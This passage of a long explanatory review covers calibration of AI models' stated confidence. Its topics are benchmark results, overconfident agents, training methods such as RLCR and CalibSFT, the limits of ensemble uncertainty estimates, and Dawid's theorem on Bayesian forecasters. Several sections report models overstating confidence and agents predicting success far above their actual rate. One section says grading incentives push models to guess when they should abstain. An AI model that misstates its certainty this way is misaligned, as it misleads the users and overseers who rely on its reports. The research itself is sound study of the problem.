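So the researchers could compare each stated confidence with a known probability, which is rarely possible with questions that have one right answer.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the real chance rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46. The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, which alone can make them overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about the same "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s.

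A model's measured overconfidence therefore depends as much on how hard the test is as on the model. A model that always says 80% is 30 points overconfident on a test where it gets half the answers right, and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval. The five reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a real chance of 54.2%, and had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance. For the six ordinary chat models, stated confidence averaged 66.5% against 52.8%, with a correlation of 0.48. It's hard to know how much of the difference is due to reasoning, because the chat group included older and much smaller models, and both groups were prompted to think step by step. Models can also calculate the odds for life expectancy, or may even have seen the tables in training, which is true of few questions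 people bring to a chatbot.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, shows what happens to the ConfidenceBench leaders when the questions get harder. Scale AI, which publishes the rankings, uses the models' stated confidence to compute a root mean square calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (gap in bin b)² )

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the company's results as of 18 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with a calibration error of 46 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with an error of 50. Models that got about 5% right had errors of around 80. On ConfidenceBench, Claude's expected calibration error was only 7 points. This difference is too large to result from the exam's use of RMS error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and so gives large ones more weight. No gap can exceed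 100 points, so with the same bins an average gap of 7 corresponds to an RMS error of 26 at most.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the measured overconfidence, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. The same article reports an outside investigation suggesting that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Meyer and colleagues found similar mistakes in the answers to trivia questions. One official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but a model correctly answered eight. After they checked every apparent error by hand, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other, and much of the apparent miscalibration disappeared.

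### Newer models and longer answers

The two models in that trivia test, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, were well calibrated once the answer key was corrected. Their expected calibration errors were 0.029 and 0.048, though these figures are rough because each model gave so few wrong answers. The result also depended on asking for confidence along with the answer. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash afterwards for the chance that its answer was true, its average estimate was 78%, which was 13 points too low.

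To test answers longer than the few words a trivia question needs, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five statements about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each statement. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the statements with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence figures. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 statements, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported statements and 83% for the contradicted ones. Across the 88 statements that could be judged, average confidence was about 91% and accuracy was 94%.

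Calibration was good on average, but an "83%" next to a false statement gives the reader little warning. Five errors are too few to show much about how well the figures separate true statements from false ones. Collecting more errors would take a lot of human checking, because the automatic judge marked 20 statements as contradicted and was wrong about 15 of them.

Developers' reports can also cover a related behaviour, whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without access to documents. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. This change is worse for a user who treats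 an answer as a sign that the model knows, even though the model gets more questions right.

Models show signs of progress in a narrower task, judging another model's work. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer commercial models' verdicts agree better with their stated confidence, at least with prompts designed for this. This consistency makes the confidence figures easier to use but doesn't show that they match accuracy.

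### Agents

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search program or a code editor. Its stated confidence has to account for possible errors at every step, and in most measurements that confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it also held many others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers in the clean condition, averaging 98%, but got only 83% right. In the buried condition, it still averaged 98% confidence and got 79% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 came closer, averaging 92% confidence with 89% accuracy in the clean condition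 and 88% confidence with 81% accuracy in the buried one. But these averages don't show that when Fable 5 stated a confidence in the eighties, it was right only 65% of the time in both conditions.

Sánchez's grading program also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, the six models stated at least 80% confidence on 72% of their wrong answers in the buried condition. A provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%. Confident errors remained common under every grading Sánchez tried, but the study is small, so the exact gaps between confidence and accuracy deserve little weight.

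Computer-checked proofs avoid much of that problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade a much harder test. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. Agents running the model then worked on the list for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or because their statements were unclear or flawed. The model's stated chances implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

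| Stated chance | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its forecasts of success were far off, with an expected calibration error of 0.513. It often treated a promising reduction of the problem as nearly a full proof. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Problems with a stated chance of at least 75% were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many proofs to expect. The evidence for the ranking is also limited, because it includes only nine successes, several of which came from closely related problems.

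The design probably makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on problems chosen by someone else. If a model's estimates are partly noise and it keeps only the problems it rates above 50%, it will keep many that it has overrated and discard many that it has underrated. The same error can occur when people ask a chatbot which of their problems it can solve.

Overconfidence also appears on more routine work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterward, when the agent could inspect its work, though the differences were not always statistically significant. Telling the agent to look for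 bugs in the result, instead of asking whether it was right, gave the best calibration.

This fits an explanation in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which reports overconfidence with all three ways of asking for confidence that it compares. The explanation is that an agent that has committed to a course of action tends to produce reasons for it rather than objections. If so, more reasoning would not fix the overconfidence, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that extra reasoning hardly changed how far agents overestimated their own scores. More information about the task, especially a description of the procedure to follow, did reduce the error. Reasoning may therefore help a model judge the odds in a well-defined question, as on LifeEval, without helping it foresee what will go wrong in a long task.

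### Why models overstate their confidence

Research from 2022 to 2024, which Meyer and colleagues review, had already found that language models could often judge their own answers but overstated their confidence, and that the wording of the request mattered a great deal. Researchers have proposed three main causes of this overconfidence.

Part of a chatbot's training teaches it to produce the answers that people prefer. If people like an assured tone, a model may learn to sound assured whether or not it is right. Michael and colleagues consider this plausible and cite earlier evidence for it, but their own study doesn't test it. A general push towards higher confidence also wouldn't easily explain why the same models were underconfident on easy questions.

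Grading may encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to train a model that always answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of research from OpenAI, makes this argument and adds that strategic guessing can raise both accuracy and the number of errors. Deducting points for wrong answers would remove the incentive to make guesses that are unlikely to be right.

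This better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they state inflated percentages, since a model could guess and then state 30% confidence. But a reward that doesn't depend on the stated figure does nothing to make that figure accurate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, while the expected calibration error fell only from 34 points to 32.

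The third proposed cause is imitation. People usually estimate chances in round numbers, and language models learn from what people write. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the chat models' figures on LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were multiples of five. The rounding is good evidence that models copy the form of human estimates. Whether they also copy human overconfidence is harder to establish, because a model that estimates its own accuracy imprecisely would show the hard-easy effect even if it had never been trained on human estimates.

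### Training models to state calibrated confidence

If an untouched figure drifts because no reward depends on it, the obvious remedy is to reward it. A method called RLCR does this with the Brier score. For an answer with outcome z (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and stated confidence c, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

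As with the Brier score, a model gets the highest reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by being right more often. If only the Brier score were rewarded, a model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence.

Wang and colleagues found that this works less well than the formula suggests, because the models start with a narrow range of habits. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers carried a confidence below 50%, even among the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training used here, can only reward what the model actually does. If πᵢ is the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it and J is the average reward over all values, then training changes the model's score for that value in proportion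 to

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

A model that says "40%" once in a thousand answers will hardly learn to say it more often, however well it would pay.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples across the whole range of confidence levels. The model generates 50 answers to each training question. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20% were right, the target is 60% for a right answer and 10% for a wrong one, which averages to 20% over all 50 answers. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target level. It learns to state confidence from both right and wrong answers but learns to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones. RLCR then follows as before.

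All the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems. The researchers then tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and on eight other sets, covering trivia, reading and general reasoning:

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers | 64% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
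| RLCR | 65% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The best result on mathematics is a large improvement, with no loss of accuracy. Calibration error fell by 26 points on mathematics and 29 on the other tests, but it started higher on those tests, so 18 points remain. Discrimination improved less on the other tests, where the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.71, than on mathematics, where it rose from 0.72 to 0.86. CalibSFT also helped four other training methods, but their calibration errors outside mathematics were still 17 to 19 points. A user of such a model would see well-founded confidence figures on algebra and inflated ones on history, without any indication on the screen that their reliability differs.

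Training did not remove the hard-easy effect either. After RLCR alone, accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower. CalibSFT strengthened the link between average confidence and accuracy across test sets. These results all come from small open models, and we don't yet know whether the largest commercial models would gain as much.

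A developer who can't retrain a model can correct its language afterwards. Yeh and colleagues estimate how confident an answer would sound to readers and convert that into a probability μ. They then adjust it with a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

μ′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)))

With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, an answer that sounds 90% sure would be adjusted to 65%. The program then looks up hedging phrases that readers would take to mean about 65%, and another language model rewrites the answer to include them, so "definitely" might become "probably". Across five open models and three sets of questions, this method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the curve. Like any relabelling, though, the curve can't separate right answers from wrong ones that originally sounded just as sure.

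## What does a model's own error estimate leave out?

Developers can measure how much a language model overstates its confidence by testing it on questions with known answers. An ensemble of networks seems more useful because it gives an error estimate for each new case before anyone knows the answer. If the networks disagree, some of them must be wrong, but when they agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, and their predictions alone can't reveal it. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that the common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, are therefore "fundamentally incomplete". Their argument builds on a standard statistical result that splits a prediction's error into noise, bias and variance.

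### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a network predicts a quantity y, such as the length of a taxi ride, from some information x. The outcome is

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true average for such cases and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The network's prediction f̂(x) depends partly on chance: on which data went into its training, and on random choices during training, such as the network's starting values. Imagine repeating the whole process many times with fresh data and fresh random choices, and call the average prediction f̄(x). The error of any one network is then

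y − f̂ = ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

Now square this and average over outcomes and networks. The cross terms disappear, because ε averages to zero whatever the network predicts, and f̄ − f̂ averages to zero by the definition of f̄. That leaves

average squared error = σ² + (f − f̄)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²]

The noise σ² is the aleatoric uncertainty, which no model can remove. *Bias* is f − f̄, the error that remains after averaging the predictions of every network that training might have produced. *Variance*, the last term, measures how far individual networks' predictions scatter around that average. Squared bias and variance together make up the epistemic uncertainty, since perfect knowledge of f would remove both.

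The variance has two sources. If D stands for the dataset,

variance = E_D[Var(f̂ | D)] + Var_D(E[f̂ | D])

Here E_D[Var(f̂ | D)] is the scatter among networks trained on the same data, and Var_D(E[f̂ | D]) is how much their average varies from one dataset to another. The members of an ordinary ensemble are all trained on one dataset and differ only in their random choices, so their spread estimates the first term but misses the second. The spread also misses the bias, because it measures how far the predictions are from each other and would not change if every prediction were 5 higher.

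### A knowledge gap that looks like randomness

Suppose the true average is 10, the noise variance is 1, and every member of an ensemble predicts close to 7. The squared bias is about 9, but the spread of the predictions is near zero.

Ordinary training can cause this kind of agreement. Developers use *regularization*, which limits how strongly a network responds to its training data, to stop it from fitting noise. A crude equivalent would be to average ten measurements and multiply the result by 0.7. The plain average is unbiased and has a variance of 0.1. Multiplying by 0.7 cuts the variance to 0.049, but if the true value is 10, the typical estimate falls to 7. This is too much regularization for ten good measurements, but milder regularization also makes estimates vary less partly by making them more biased.

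Many networks also estimate the noise. Alongside its prediction, such a network outputs a variance s², and training minimises

loss = (y − f̂)² / (2s²) + ½ ln s²

The first term penalises a variance that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero shows that the best value is the average squared error:

s² = (f − f̂)² + σ² = 9 + 1 = 10

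The loss depends only on the difference between outcome and prediction, so a persistent error of 3 affects it just as random scatter would. The system would report a noise variance of 10 and almost no epistemic uncertainty. Its 95% range, about 0.8 to 13.2, would contain nearly every outcome, but the system would wrongly attribute nearly all of that width to noise. A user would conclude that the outcome is very unpredictable, although a better model could predict it to within about 2.

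The noise estimate can absorb the bias only if the training data include similar cases. Suppose there are none, and the network carries over a prediction of 7 and a noise variance of 1 from other cases, but the true average for the new cases is 10. Its 95% range would be about 5 to 9 and would contain the outcome only 15% of the time.

The type of model also affects how certain it appears where data are missing. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with two classifiers and a point far from any training data. A linear classifier, which can draw only straight boundaries, assigns the point to one class with high confidence because its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries leaves the point's class uncertain.

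### The simulation

To measure what the estimates miss, Jiménez and colleagues needed a task with a known truth, so they generated data from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε, with noise variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, this function goes through more than seven full waves with hardly any noise. From 0.4 to 1 it slopes gently, but the noise is much larger. A good estimate should therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

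The researchers trained an ensemble of ten networks on one dataset. For comparison, they drew 20 datasets from the formula and trained ten networks on each. The variance among these 200 networks includes both the scatter within a dataset and the change between datasets, so it serves as a reference. They also tested other methods, including approximations to the Bayesian average over all possible network parameters. The table shows the average variance from some of them:

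| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble with resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Bayes by backpropagation | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 training points, the ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference. As the theory predicts, the two were much closer when the researchers excluded variation between datasets from the reference. Training each member on a different random subset of the data should help capture that variation, but it did not raise the estimate here.

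Jiménez and colleagues describe the estimates as systematically too low, which is true of the ensembles and dropout but not of every method. With 100 data points, the three Bayesian approximations at the bottom of the table gave estimates above the reference, and two of these were at least 50 times the reference. The researchers attribute high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the function from so little data, rather than to a correct measurement of the variance.

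Even the reference ensemble's error estimate leaves out bias. The ensemble's average bias with 100 points was 0.147, which implies an average squared bias of at least 0.147², or 0.022, three times its reported variance. The problem was worst on the left, where the networks smoothed over the waves, made similar predictions and included their errors in their noise estimates. With more data, the spread of their predictions shrank even where those predictions were still wrong.

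The researchers found a similar but smaller shortfall with real data on New York taxi rides. They divided 1.2 million rides into 100 separate sets and trained five networks on each to obtain a reference value for the variance. An ensemble trained on 1% of the rides gave an average variance of 0.0083, about two thirds of the reference value of 0.0129. Three other methods overestimated the variance, two of them several times over.

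### A lower bound, with exceptions

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully estimated without the true distribution of outcomes. For example, if every network again predicts 7 and reports a noise variance of 10, the true average could be 7 with a noise variance of 10, or 10 with a noise variance of 1. The predictions, the spread and the noise estimate are the same in both cases, so no calculation using only these numbers can tell them apart. Users could distinguish the cases by checking actual outcomes, which would average 7 in the first and 10 in the second.

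The researchers therefore recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods of estimating uncertainty. They also recommend reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds, because squared bias can't be negative and epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least as large as the variance.

But this fails if the method overestimates the variance, as several did in both experiments. Ordinary ensembles can do so too. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the exact spread for linear models with more parameters than training examples. The spread is proportional to α², where α is the size of the random starting values, so doubling α quadruples the spread without changing the data or what anyone could learn from them. An ensemble's spread is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound, though reading it as one is a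 sensible precaution against false reassurance.

### Bigger models and more data

Modern networks can be biased even if they are flexible enough to fit almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues divide bias into *approximation error*, which arises when no model of the chosen type can match the truth, and *estimation bias*, which arises because training on limited data, with regularization, tends to miss even the best model of that type. A very flexible network removes the approximation error but not the estimation bias.

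*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows this trade-off in a simulated task with known true probabilities, where networks sort points into two classes separated by a curved boundary. Networks with only one or two hidden units could not represent the curve and were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Wider networks removed this extra uncertainty but more data did not, so a user would have mistaken it for noise. With 20,000 training points, widening the network brought its predictions close to the true probabilities. With only 200, the widest networks almost memorised their data and became overconfident, and their predictions were further from the true probabilities than those of medium-width networks.

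In the example with predictions of 7, the noise estimate was too high because the network missed its own training data by 3. Memorising can instead make the estimate too low, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has hardly any errors to learn from.

More data of the same kind reduces the variance between datasets, but it doesn't test the choices that all the models share. In the study of ovarian cancer risk by Barreñada and colleagues, doctors would recommend surgery above a risk of 10%. When the researchers varied only the training sample, an average of 6% of models trained on 400 patients gave a patient a different recommendation from the majority. With 10,000 patients, that fell to 1%. When they also varied the type of model, the measurements and the hospital, the same increase in patients reduced the disagreement only from 12% to 11%.

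### What would reduce the uncertainty?

Young shows that whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data are added. A model might be trained only on tosses of fair coins from one drawer, then asked about a coin from a second drawer. That coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 10% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. A million more tosses of coins from the first drawer would provide no information about it, but a few tosses of the coin itself would probably show which kind it is.

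Young simulated a problem with this structure and trained ensembles of eight networks on many versions of it. The best available answer is 50%, and all the networks learned to give it. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%. Its disagreement, the total entropy minus the members' average entropy, would be

H(0.5) − H(0.1) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368

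The eight networks' actual disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Further training made the error estimate worse because all eight learned the same compromise, 50%. That answer is perfectly calibrated over many such coins, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem. A user would see eight networks agreeing on 50% and conclude that the outcome is pure chance.

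Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Alamri and colleagues go further, arguing that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without saying what would reduce it, which could be more data, more computation or a more flexible model. Knowing what would reduce the uncertainty is more useful to users than a single epistemic figure, because they then know what to do next.

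Researchers still disagree about whether systems can separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that neither kind has a universally accepted definition. They released 13 partly artificial datasets with known answers so that others can directly test methods for separating the two.

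There is also evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the epistemic estimates were related to the system's mistakes, while the aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimates matched how much people disagreed about an input, but only in datasets that recorded such disagreement. Several people's judgements of the same input are direct evidence of its ambiguity, much as repeated measurements would be direct evidence of the noise in the example with a true average of 10. With enough measurements, a system in that example could learn that the noise variance is 1 and attribute the rest of its error to lack of knowledge.

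### Learning from past errors

Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals bias, so a developer can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The developer runs the first model on cases it did not train on, records the squared errors, and trains the second model to predict them from the same inputs. In the example, the squared errors would average 10. A method called direct epistemic uncertainty prediction then subtracts the error that even the best possible predictor would make, which is the noise variance of 1. The remaining 9 is the epistemic uncertainty, which includes the bias that the ensemble's spread did not measure.

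Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that using a second model to predict the first model's errors is robust to bias in the first. But this method needs known outcomes, and separating noise from the rest of the error needs an independent estimate of the noise. The second model also has bias and variance. If the first model is badly wrong for a small group of patients, a second model that smooths over that group will understate the error for them. A third model could learn to predict the second one's errors, but it would need still more outcomes and could fail in the same way. Probes of a language model's internal state are also error predictors and have the same limits.

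Outcomes can also show whether an ensemble's spread is the right size. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for this as a complement to the argument by Jiménez and colleagues. Take all the questions on which five networks give probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. Their average is 60% and their variance is 0.052. If q is the share of these questions on which the event happens, then

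average of (network's probability − q)² = 0.052 + (0.6 − q)²

If q is 60%, the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the observed frequency equals the predictions' variance, so the spread passes the test. If q is 80%, the average squared distance is 0.092, and the spread understates it by 0.04, the squared bias. Hoarau calls a spread that always passes "epistemically calibrated" and proves that such a spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction, so it can't indicate bias.

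Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because q is an average over a group. Young's networks would pass even though each coin's true chance of heads is 10% or 90%. They all output 50% and the coins land heads half the time overall, so both sides of the equation are zero.

Alamri and colleagues define a gap that measures how far the wrong type of model distorts the uncertainty. It is the uncertainty of the best model of the chosen type minus the uncertainty in reality. A nonzero gap means the type of model is wrong, but a gap of zero doesn't prove that it is right. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain when the true chance is 70% is wrong but exactly as uncertain as reality. So they add a "grounding" term for the distance between the average prediction and the truth, which is the squared bias when using squared error. Computing either quantity requires the true probabilities,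 which they had because they created the task. The definitions specify precisely what is missing from a model's own estimate, but they don't give a deployed system a way to calculate it.

### How much error do different models share?

Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes than the members of an ordinary ensemble. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six language models from four families. Each model answered 60 survey questions as if it were a randomly chosen person from one of 12 countries. Real surveys provided the true share of people who chose each option.

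The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and their disagreement could not reflect that shared part. Disagreement was still informative about the rest. It separated invalid from valid estimates for single countries with an AUROC of 0.71, where Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off.

The AUROC was 0.87 for differences between two countries. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, that shared error cancels when someone subtracts one country's figure from the other's. Error that was constant across countries made up 65% of the shared error.

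Because of that constancy, Zerhoudi could also correct the estimates by measuring the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from their estimates for the other five. In those five countries, the average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The correction moved all the estimates for a question by the same amount, so the models disagreed exactly as much as before, and the improvement came entirely from the human answers used to measure the error.

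Zerhoudi also simulated having people check the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict, the invalid share fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement was useful for deciding what to check first, but even the strongest agreement between models was not a good reason to skip the check.

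## Could a perfectly consistent forecaster discover its own miscalibration?

Even an ideal forecaster can be miscalibrated without discovering it. Such a forecaster never contradicts itself, remembers every outcome and draws every conclusion that its beliefs allow. Yet it is always certain that its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run, even when they won't. Statisticians and philosophers have studied this forecaster since the early 1980s, usually with the weather as their example. Real models also have limited data and imperfect training, but fixing those problems would not remove the need for an outside check.

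### Dawid's theorem

The ideal forecaster is *coherent*, meaning its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Before the first day, it assigns a probability to every possible course of the weather. Each evening, it works out the chance of rain tomorrow given the weather so far. Statisticians call such a forecaster Bayesian.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, worked out what it must believe about its own record. Choose some days to test it on, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one. The choice can depend on the past and on the forecast but not on the day's own weather, since otherwise someone could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad. Let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on the i-th chosen day and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the forecast. Dawid proved that if the chosen days never run out, then

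(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) → 0 as n grows, with probability one

Because this probability is the forecaster's own, the theorem means the forecaster is certain that, in the long run, it will rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast near 30%.

The proof rests on errors that cancel. If the forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, it expects an error of +0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, which averages to zero. The same holds for every forecast after every possible history, so past errors never lead it to expect another error in the same direction. By its own reckoning the errors are uncorrelated, and each has a variance p(1 − p) of at most 1/4. Therefore

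variance of the average error over n days ≤ 1/(4n)

The forecaster thus expects its average error to have a typical size of at most 5 percentage points over 100 days and half a point over 10,000. Dawid's full proof also uses a standard theorem about sums of such errors to show that the average converges to zero.

Every step uses the forecaster's own probabilities. If the real chance of rain were 50% on the days with a forecast of 30%, the errors would average +0.2 and not cancel. Coherence does not prevent this. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, so the theorem applies to them as it does to a good meteorologist's. Good and bad forecasters are therefore equally certain that they are calibrated, and their certainty is not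 evidence that they are.

Suppose a forecaster treats each day's weather as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely at first. After r rainy days out of n, it puts the chance of rain the next day at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on 30% of days overall, but on 60% of the days after a rainy day and 17% of the days after a dry one, the forecasts settle near 30%. That is right overall but 30 points too low after rain. The forecaster never corrects this, even with the whole record, because it started out certain that the order of the days doesn't matter.

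If the forecaster had started with a small probability that rainy days cluster, it would have learned the pattern. Bayesian forecasters are good at correcting mistakes they allowed for in advance. But the theorem also applies to the enlarged set of beliefs, so the improved forecaster is just as certain of its calibration as the old one. It can't assign a 5% probability to its beliefs as a whole proving miscalibrated, because under the theorem that probability must be zero.

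The forecaster can't coherently adjust its figures afterwards either. Suppose that each evening it names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that the maximum is higher on 80 of the first 100 days. By its own calculation, the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion. It must still give a 50% chance that the next day's maximum will exceed the next temperature it names, because it took the whole record into account when choosing that temperature. If it changed the 50% to 80%, it would be giving the same event two different probabilities based on the same information.

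### Snow whenever the forecast is low

The forecaster's certainty would be justified if some coherent set of beliefs produced calibrated forecasts whatever the weather did. Dawid thought this doubtful but possible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is impossible. Dawid gave the simplest demonstration in his published comment on that proof, and Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the idea behind it to Putnam in 1963.

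Imagine an adversary who controls the weather and hears each forecast first. The adversary makes it snow if the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. Here are ten days against the forecaster that uses (r + 1)/(n + 2), with r now counting snowy days:

| Day | Snowy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 33% | snow |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | dry |
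| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | snow |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 43% | snow |
| 7 | 3 of 6 | 50% | dry |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 44% | snow |
| 9 | 4 of 8 | 50% | dry |
| 10 | 4 of 9 | 45% | snow |

It snowed on none of the five days with a forecast of 50% and on all five of the other days, when the forecast averaged 41%. No other method that announces a single figure each day can avoid this miscalibration. Every forecast below 50% is too low by more than 50 points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50. Within each group the errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel.

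This forecaster's probabilities make every arrangement of five snowy and five dry days equally likely, so the strict alternation in the record is no more surprising than an irregular sequence. The forecaster announces 50% again for day 11.

The adversary is only a way to find a sequence of weather that this forecaster predicts badly. The forecaster would do just as badly if the weather happened to alternate between dry and snowy days without an adversary. A different forecaster could spot the pattern and predict every day correctly, but applying the adversary's rule to that forecaster would produce a different sequence, on which it would fail.

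The weather in Oakes's own example is less extreme. Rain is still random, but its chance depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 50%, the chance of rain is x + 50%, and if x is higher, the chance is 100% − x. The forecast therefore never equals the actual chance of rain. For example, the chance is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 20% when the forecast is 80%.

### Is failure typical?

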